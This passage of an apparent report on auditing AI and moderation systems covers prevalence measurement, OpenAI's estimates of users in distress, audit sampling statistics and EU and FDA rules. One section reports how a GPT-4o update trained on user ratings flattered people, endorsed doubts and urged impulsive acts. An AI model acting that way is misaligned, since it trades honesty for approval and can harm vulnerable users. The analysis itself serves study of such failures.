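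| Rule-breaking posts | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, found first by the platform | 600 | 1,900 |
| Removed after a user's report | 400 | 100 |
| Never removed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Proactive rate | 60% | 95% |
| Share of rule-breaking posts removed | 50% | 33% |

The rate can rise even if the platform does nothing differently. If users in the first year had sent only 100 useful reports instead of 400, perhaps because the report button was harder to find, the proactive rate would have been 86%.

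The second measure is prevalence, the share of all views that are views of rule-breaking content. Facebook estimates it by sampling views and labeling the content viewed (Facebook, 2019). A post with a million views is therefore a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one. The company compares this to measuring pollutants in the air people breathe. Prevalence counts views of posts that the platform never detected, posts that it removed only after people had seen them, and posts that it wrongly left up.

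*Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) gives both measures for hate speech. The proactive rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97% since the company began reporting it. Prevalence had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters, to 0.05%, or five views in 10,000. Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, wrote that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence the most important measure. Meta still publishes proactive figures. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These figures don't show how many scam ads people saw.

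Counts of removed posts, like a hospital's count of blood clots, depend on how hard someone looks. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that removals of hateful posts on Facebook fell to their lowest number since 2018 after Meta limited proactive enforcement to its most serious policies. Meta was searching less for hateful posts, so the drop alone doesn't show that hate declined. Because prevalence comes from a separate sample, it could still show that violent content and harassment had increased.

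Changes in labelling can alter measured prevalence even when the sample is random. Late in 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. It also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence. The next report, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), credits large language models with reducing nudity on Facebook by closing gaps in enforcement. If similar models both remove posts and label the sample, they may miss the same posts in both tasks, and measured prevalence will then fall further than true prevalence.

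### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

A chat provider can measure prevalence too, but it has to decide what to count. A private conversation usually has one viewer, compared with as many as a million for a public post, and a sample of messages gives more weight to people who write a lot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives figures for both users and messages. The last column applies the user rates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

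| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because some users showed more than one kind of sign. In the second row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

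To produce such figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem and had outside clinicians review its definitions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5's release in August 2025. If the sample was random, it included conversations that no classifier had flagged and no user had complained about, which is a major advantage over the other routes. OpenAI called the results its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. It also explained that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result when events are this rare.

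The main reason is false positives. Suppose a detector examines 1 million users and flags 700, or 0.07%, and that it catches 80% of the people who really show signs of psychosis or mania. The number of real cases then depends on how often it flags other users by mistake:

| Other users wrongly flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Users with real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 700 | 875 |
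| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 600 | 750 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 250 |
| 7 in 10,000 | 700 | 0 | 0 |

A detector that is right about 99.95% of unaffected users would therefore make the problem look almost three times as common as it is. Missed cases matter less here. If there were no false flags and the detector caught only half of the real cases, there would be 1,400 of them, twice as many as if it caught them all. False positives would hardly matter for a common condition, because if the detector flagged 100,000 of the million users, 500 mistakes would change the estimate little.

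The problem can be worse if one flagged message is enough to count a user. If someone sends 100 harmless messages a week, an error rate of seven in a million messages gives a 0.07% chance of a false flag that week. Heavy users would be flagged by mistake most often, which could make heavy use look more dangerous than it is.

OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But the company did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates, or say whether it had corrected for them. Correcting for them would require knowing the false-positive rate to within a few cases in 10,000, which would mean checking a great many harmless conversations by hand.

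The true figures could also be higher, because some people in a crisis never mention it to a chatbot. Mental health professionals told *The New York Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, and pointed to studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Those studies estimate how many people might be vulnerable, though, so they do not contradict an estimate of how many show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

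Even perfect figures would not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because people with psychosis would use chatbots whether or not chatbots made them worse. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied that question by surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. These results did not depend on anyone flagging a conversation, but lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, which could also explain the pattern.

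OpenAI also measured how often the model responded badly to users in distress, and the result depended on which conversations it examined. In recent real conversations about severe mental health problems, an October update led to an estimated 65% fewer responses that fell short of the company's guidelines. In a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the rate of such responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI chose these test cases because the model was likely to fail them, and it cautioned that their error rates do not represent ordinary use. Pairs of clinicians judging the same response agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

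### When users' ratings trained the model

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model's responses are scored and it becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

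Such ratings are selective labels, because most users never press either button. Suppose 1,000 people with poor business plans get flattering advice, and 60 press thumbs-up and 5 press thumbs-down. Another 1,000 with similar plans get candid advice, and 30 press thumbs-up and 20 press thumbs-down. The approval rate is 92% for flattery and 60% for candour, although at least 93% of each group gave no rating. A model trained on these ratings will learn to flatter, and its flattery will affect the next set of ratings, much as police patrols affect the crime records that guide later patrols.

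Asking a random sample of users for ratings would correct for who chooses to respond, but people might still prefer flattery, and OpenAI's test suggests that they did. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI can record whether users come back even if they never leave a rating, so missing ratings cannot fully explain the failure. The test measured whether people liked the model, which was a poor guide to whether it was good for them.

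OpenAI's other tests did not detect the problem either. The model did well on the standard behaviour tests, and the company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had liked it. The Times reporters note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

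The ratings may not have been the only cause. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes that had each seemed beneficial had together weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check. It did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics were good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and sometimes to test new models with volunteers before release.

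Those changes address the weakness better than another promise in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. People who come to depend on a chatbot may stay satisfied for a long time, while people it has harmed may stop using it and drop out of the data. Public protest also gave incomplete evidence of the problem. It led OpenAI to return to its March version, but Altman later said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included that version.

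### What incident reports can count

Researchers can also use public records such as the AI Incident Database, which collects news stories and voluntary submissions about harm from AI. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) calls such records essential but selective, because they cover only events visible enough for someone to report.

Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect, but many do not, and a news story or lawsuit can prompt many reports of events that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people in one year, and 1% of the cases reach a database. The next year it harms 500, but after a widely publicised lawsuit 6% of the cases reach the database. The database will show an increase from 10 cases to 30, although half as many people were harmed.

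Drug safety analysts partly get around this by comparing reports with one another. If 20% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 5% for other drugs, the drug deserves a closer look, even though nobody knows how many patients had liver damage. The comparison depends on people being about equally likely to report any of a drug's side effects, so it fails if publicity has linked the drug to liver damage in particular. A similar comparison of chatbots would fail after heavy coverage of suicides involving one product.

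Reports are much better at revealing that a kind of harm exists than at measuring how common it is. The March 2025 emails came from an unrepresentative group of users, yet they alerted OpenAI to behaviour that its classifiers were not designed to find. A provider could use such reports to decide what to look for, then estimate how often it occurs from a random sample of conversations.

### A proposal for "AI epidemiology"

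Tempest-Walters proposes a more systematic record for workplaces where professionals take advice from AI, such as hospitals, banks and law firms. For every exchange, a language model would fill in most of eight fields: the task, the AI's conclusion, its reasons, how serious an error would be, how well the conclusion fits the applicable policy, how well the evidence supports the reasons, whether the expert overrode the advice, and what the expert chose instead. The institution could then look for kinds of advice that often score badly, without having to understand the AI's internal workings.

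Recording every exchange avoids the selection that distorts complaints and incident reports, but the evidence so far covers only whether a model's scores are repeatable. In a demonstration with 19 invented rheumatology patients, a model twice scored 57 treatment plans from two AI models and a board of specialists. Its policy scores matched exactly for 84% of plans, and its evidence scores for 81%.

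However, a judge can repeat the same mistake. The specialists' plans scored higher than GPT-4's on policy but slightly lower on evidence, partly because the judge gave no credit for sound reasoning that was missing from the official guideline. The demonstration did not compare the judge's scores with independent experts' scores or real patients' outcomes. Tempest-Walters leaves those comparisons to later studies.

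The proposal is also open to surveillance bias, because experts check high-stakes advice more carefully and may override it more often even if it is no worse. Tempest-Walters suggests comparing cases with the same level of risk, but the judge rated 52 of the 57 plans as high-risk, so grouping by risk would hardly separate the plans in a setting like this. Experts would also see the scores and might override advice because of them, so Tempest-Walters wants to validate the scores against later outcomes instead of overrides.

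As with hospital alerts, outcomes can mislead. Experts who see a low score may correct the advice before it harms anyone, which makes the score look wrong. Scoring past advice that experts gave or received without seeing any scores would avoid this problem.

The scheme would be hard to extend to ordinary chat. Tempest-Walters limits it to settings with an identifiable body of evidence, written policies and accountable professionals who can overrule the AI, and someone using ChatGPT alone has none of these. The proposal offers a way to standardise records, which epidemiology needs, but it does not yet link those records to harm.

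### Random samples and privacy

A random sample of conversations would answer many of these questions, but most of the people in it would have done nothing to justify a stranger reading their messages. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations to improve its responses. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. European law requires companies to tell people how they use personal data. Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that this duty falls on the company that collects the data (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

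Letting users opt out protects them, but it also excludes them from the sample. Sheahan's AI judges examined only conversations whose users allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If 20% of users opt out and 0.07% of the others show signs of psychosis, the rate among all users could be anywhere from 0.056% to just over 20%, without any assumption about the people who opted out. Such bounds were informative for bail, but they are nearly useless for a harm this rare. If the signs are at most three times as common among people who opt out, the upper limit falls to about 0.1%. However, auditors cannot confirm that assumption from the sample, and people who fear surveillance may be especially likely to opt out.

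Summaries can reduce how much people have to read. In Sheahan's method, AI models group the problems they find and describe the common themes, and the published examples are paraphrases without direct quotations. A provider could go further and show its staff only themes that many conversations share, so that no summary describes one identifiable person, but this would hide rare harms. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a harm that affects one in 10,000 would appear about ten times, so a rule that hid themes with fewer than 50 conversations would hide it.

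Summaries also depend on the model that writes them. If it describes a user's delusion as the plot of a novel, nobody who reads only the summary will notice the error. It makes sense to have a model label a large random sample and people read a much smaller random selection, including conversations the model labelled harmless. The readers don't need to know who wrote the messages, but removing names and places can make it harder to tell a delusion from a real dispute with a neighbour. The provider could also ask the selected users for permission first, but those in the deepest distress might be the least likely to answer.

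## Planning an audit: what to log and how many unflagged cases to check

A chat provider that reads a random sample of conversations has to decide how many to read, and tax authorities and lenders have to decide how many unflagged cases to check. In the example from the start, a system flagged 1,000 of 10,000 cases and reviewers confirmed 300 of them. Reviewers then checked a random 450 of the 9,000 unflagged cases and found 10 more true cases, which gave estimates of 200 missed cases and 60% sensitivity.

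### How many checks are enough

The table shows what an auditor could conclude from smaller and larger samples that turned up true cases at the same rate.

| Random checks | True cases found | Missed cases (95% interval) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 5 | 65 to 460 | 39% to 82% |
| 450 | 10 | 95 to 365 | 45% to 76% |
| 900 | 20 | 125 to 305 | 49% to 71% |
| 1,800 | 40 | 145 to 270 | 53% to 68% |

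Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks. (The last interval should really be about a tenth narrower, because 1,800 checks cover a fifth of all the unflagged cases.)

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many true cases the checks find. If they find $k$, the margin of error is roughly $2/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires about 100 true cases. Finding that many would take about 4,500 checks in this example, and about a million for a harm that affects one unflagged case in 10,000. If $n$ random checks find no true cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. In this example, the system could still have missed as many as 60 cases after 450 checks that found none.

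An auditor who wants to compare groups of people needs enough checks in each group. If a tenth of the unflagged cases belong to one group, 450 random checks will include about 45 from that group, probably with only one true case among them. A separate random sample from that group would be better.

The operator should also decide beforehand which result would change its plans. If it would replace any system with a sensitivity below 40%, the 450 checks are enough to justify keeping this one. If the minimum is 50%, even 900 checks are not quite enough.

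### Getting more out of 450 checks

If the scores are reasonably accurate, missed cases will cluster just below the threshold. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged cases contain 160 of the 200 missed ones, and the other 8,000 contain 40. The auditor spreads half of the 450 checks over all 9,000 cases and adds the other half to the top 1,000. Each of the top 1,000 then has a 25% chance of being checked, and each of the others a 2.5% chance. The checks should find about 40 true cases in the top 1,000, each counted as 4, and about one among the rest, counted as 40, so the estimated total is again 200.

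*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) gives a general rule for such a mixture. With a budget of $n_b$ checks for $n$ cases, the chance of checking case $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\tau\,\frac{V_i}{\bar V} + 1 - \tau\right),$$

where $V_i$ measures how useful a check of that case seems, $\bar V$ is its average, and $\tau$ is the share of the budget that follows $V$. In the example, $\tau$ is 0.5. The evenly spread half preserves positivity and keeps any case from counting for more than 40. Adaptive Bin Sampling, which researchers tested on tax audits, relies on known probabilities in the same way.

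#### Machine labels that nobody has to trust

The auditor could also have a language model judge all 9,000 unflagged cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine such labels with a small number of human ones. For an average, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) writes the estimator as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr).$$

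Here $f$ is the machine's label (1 for a true case, 0 otherwise), $N$ is the number of cases that only the machine labels, and $n$ is the number that people check as well. The first term is the machine's estimate, and the second corrects it by its average error in the random sample.

Suppose the model marks 240 of the 9,000 cases, or 2.67%, as true. Among the 450 cases that people also checked, it marked 9 of the 10 true cases and 3 harmless ones. It overcounted by 2, so the correction is −2/450, or −0.44%, which lowers the estimate to 2.22%, or 200 missed cases. This estimate is more precise than the one from human checks alone because its random error comes mainly from the model's mistakes, and the sample contains only 4 of those, compared with 10 true cases.

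The correction works no matter how bad the model is, as long as people checked a random sample, their labels are right, and the model did not learn from those labels. But a bad model adds noise, and *PPI++* (2023) points out that this can make the interval wider than it would be with human labels alone. The paper offers a version of the correction that adjusts to the quality of the predictions.

#### Checking where the model is unsure

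Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, propose having people label mainly the cases where the model's confidence is low and relying on the model's labels where it is high. The auditor combines the human and model labels with the doubly robust method from the bail cases, but here the auditor knows the probability that each case goes to a person, because the auditor set it.

In the example, the model would make about 80 errors across the 9,000 cases. Suppose 72 of them fall among 900 cases where it is unsure. The auditor again spreads half the checks evenly and adds the other half to those 900. The next table compares the approaches. It uses symmetrical margins of error, which are only approximate with so few true cases.

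| How the auditor uses 450 checks | 95% margin around 200 missed cases | Margin if the model is a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks alone | ±123 | ±123 |
| More checks near the threshold | ±90 | ±164 |
| Random checks plus machine labels | ±78 | ±174 |
| Machine labels, with more checks where the model is unsure | ±47 | ±106 |

Each row of the last column assumes a different failure. For checks near the threshold, the missed cases are spread evenly over all scores. For random checks plus machine labels, the model finds only half the true cases and wrongly marks three harmless cases for each true case it finds. In the bottom row, the model makes the usual 80 errors, but they are no more common where it is unsure than where it is confident.

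A good model can therefore save a lot of work, since random checks alone would need about 1,100 cases to match the ±78. But if the model's uncertainty scores are a poor guide to its errors, using them to choose cases gives a wider margin (±106) than spreading the checks evenly and using the same machine labels (±78). *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns of this problem and proposes a more cautious rule. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call the original method brittle when measures of uncertainty are noisy, and they learn which checking probabilities give the least variable estimate. An auditor who doesn't yet know how good the scores are could start with plain random checks and use the results to plan the next round.

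### When reviewers make mistakes

All of these margins treat the reviewers' verdicts as the truth. Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, from Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. Suppose reviewers recognise a share $s$ of true cases and wrongly confirm a share $e$ of harmless ones. If the true rate is $p$, they will confirm a share $q = sp + e(1-p)$, so

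$$p = \frac{q - e}{s - e}.$$

In the example, reviewers confirmed 30% of flagged cases and 2.22% of the unflagged cases they checked. If they recognise 80% of true cases in both groups, the result depends heavily on $e$:

| Harmless cases wrongly confirmed | True cases among flagged | Missed cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | 250 | 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 367 | 139 | 73% |
| 2 in 100 | 359 | 26 | 93% |

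At an assumed error rate of 2.5 in 100, the estimated number of missed cases is negative, so either that rate is not quite right or the sample was unusual.

The formula requires error rates that are known and are the same for flagged and unflagged cases. An online calculator from Ausvet, a veterinary epidemiology company, computes confidence limits as if the rates were known exactly, but in practice they have to be measured. If reviewers judge 500 cases known to be harmless and wrongly confirm 5, the 95% interval for $e$ is 0.3% to 2.3%, nearly the whole range in the table. It may be easier to have a panel of experts re-examine the 10 finds, which would remove most false confirmations but would not recover any true cases that the reviewers missed.

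#### Two reviewers reading the same cases

Capture-recapture can estimate how many cases the reviewers missed without a known error rate. Biologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many patients are missing from two disease registers. Suppose two reviewers read the same 450 cases without seeing each other's verdicts. One finds 8 true cases and the other finds 6, including 4 that both found, so together they found 10. The second reviewer found half of the first one's cases (4 of 8). If that reviewer finds half of all true cases, the 6 finds imply a total of 12:

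$$\hat K = \frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12.$$

That leaves about two cases that neither reviewer found, which raises the estimate for all 9,000 from 200 to 240. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the reviewers' results. If the reviewers had agreed on three cases instead of four, the estimated total in the sample would be 16.

The method assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a case the first reviewer found than any other true case. This often fails because some cases are easier to spot than others, which makes the estimate too low. If the sample contained another eight true cases that neither reviewer could recognise, the estimate would still be 12. False confirmations can make the estimate too high. If two of the first reviewer's finds were false and the second reviewer had not confirmed them, the estimate should have been 9.

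This method, unlike the IRS's detection-controlled estimation, requires both reviewers to see the same case. That is easy to arrange when the case is a conversation or a loan file.

### What the operator has to record

An auditor can draw a sample of unflagged cases only if the operator keeps a record of them. A log that contains only alerts is useless for this purpose. For every case, flagged or not, the log should contain:

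| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Score | To find the cases just below the threshold and see how the missed ones are distributed |
| Threshold at the time | After a change in June, the same score can mean "unflagged" in May and "flagged" in July |
| Model version | Errors by an old version say little about its replacement |
| Probability of being checked | To weight the results |
| Action taken | Treatment, a warning or a refusal can change the outcome |
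| Source of each label | To separate random checks from complaints, reviews of flagged cases and later events |

Operators are most likely to leave out each case's probability of being checked, which is also the hardest item to reconstruct later. In the example with more checks near the threshold, reviewers found 41 true cases in 450 checks. An auditor who did not know that the probabilities were unequal would estimate 820 missed cases instead of 200, and would put sensitivity at 27%.

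The log should also show which selected cases never got a verdict. Suppose reviewers skip 50 of the 450 because the files are incomplete, and find 10 true cases in the rest. The skipped files could contain from 0 to 50 more. Even before allowing for sampling error, the estimate ranges from 200 to 1,200 missed cases, unless the auditor assumes that the skipped files resemble the others.

### Keeping the random checks out of retraining

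Developers will want to train on the random checks because they include true cases that the system missed. A system that has been retrained on those cases, or had its threshold lowered to catch them, needs a fresh random sample for its next audit, because it may flag all 10 missed cases in the old sample and still miss most of the other 190. A language model that labels cases for the audit also needs a fresh sample if it has learned from the human labels in the old one. Its errors on the old sample will be unusually rare, so the correction based on them will be too small.

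The operator can use each check for both testing and training, though this adds a three-month delay. Every quarter, it could draw a new random sample, evaluate the current version on it, and only then release the sample to developers for retraining. It would test the retrained version on the next quarter's sample. If the same people appear repeatedly, as patients and taxpayers do, the operator should assign each person to either testing or training, because a model can partly memorise someone's earlier records.

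### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

One objection to random checks is that they disturb innocent people and waste reviewers' time. In the example, 440 of the 450 random checks found nothing. Reviewers made an average of 45 random checks for each true case they found, compared with three or four checks of flagged cases.

The comparison leaves out what the operator learns from the random checks, namely that the system misses about 200 cases and whether a new version is any better. The flags also burden innocent people, 700 in this example, who may all come from one neighbourhood or profession. Random checks spread their burden evenly, because every unflagged case has the same 1 in 20 chance of being checked.

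This answers the objection better for some checks than for others. Reading a loan file that the bank already holds barely affects the applicant. A line-by-line tax audit can take up days of a taxpayer's time, and random biopsies or withheld hospital alerts could seriously harm patients. Where checks are a burden, the operator can start with records it already has and contact people only if something looks wrong. It can also use machine labels to reduce the number of checks, and stop once the interval is narrow enough for the decision. If no plausible result would change what the operator does, the objection is right and the checks are a waste.

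### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring and certain kinds of police work (Annex III) and those in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Under Article 15, these systems must be appropriately accurate throughout their lifetime, and their instructions must state their accuracy and the metrics used (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Systems that "continue to learn" after sale must also be designed to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

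Article 15 does not require anyone to check unflagged cases. Without such checks, a provider that stated its system's sensitivity would find it hard to show that the figure still holds, but it could state precision instead. The rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn, so a lender that retrains its model by hand once a year could argue that the rule does not apply. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, takes the stricter view that a loop exists whenever a system's decisions shape its later training data, and names random exploration as one of several remedies.

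The EU postponed these requirements in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 15 applies to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to those in Annex I from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

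Article 72, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to monitor their systems after sale by collecting and analysing performance data "actively and systematically", in proportion to the risks. It does not mention random samples or unflagged cases. It also does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, so the provider of a crime forecast may never receive the records that an audit would need. Article 12 requires logs that support this monitoring, but the general rules in the European Commission's *Article 12* do not require a record of each case's probability of being checked.

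The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet, and the exemption covers most systems now in use. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the EU also dropped its plan for a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, and that guidance could still recommend checking unflagged cases.

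Under strict conditions, the amendment lets providers and operators process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". An auditor could use such data to see which groups the missed cases belong to, but the amendment does not require anyone to check.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has so far mostly asked questions. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how hospitals and companies measure the performance of AI devices in use, which data they rely on and what prompts them to investigate further. None of the questions concerned patients whom a device had not flagged. The FDA accepted comments until 1 December 2025 and stressed that it was not proposing any policy.

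The request emphasized "drift", including changes in a device's inputs and outputs. These changes are easy to monitor because nobody has to check whether each case was classified correctly, but monitoring them can miss a serious failure. Suppose the number of missed cases in the example doubles from 200 to 400 because the system doesn't flag a new kind of case. It still flags 1,000 cases, reviewers still confirm 300, and the inputs look much the same. Sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 43%, but only checks of unflagged cases would reveal the drop.

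In August 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, whose topics include monitoring after sale. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

The most practical step so far is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a patient safety organisation, to build a national system for monitoring AI devices in hospitals. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the project will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse over 12 months of their data and publish the results. The project does not oblige hospitals to check unflagged patients, but those taking part could agree to check a random sample of them in the same way so that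 their figures are comparable.
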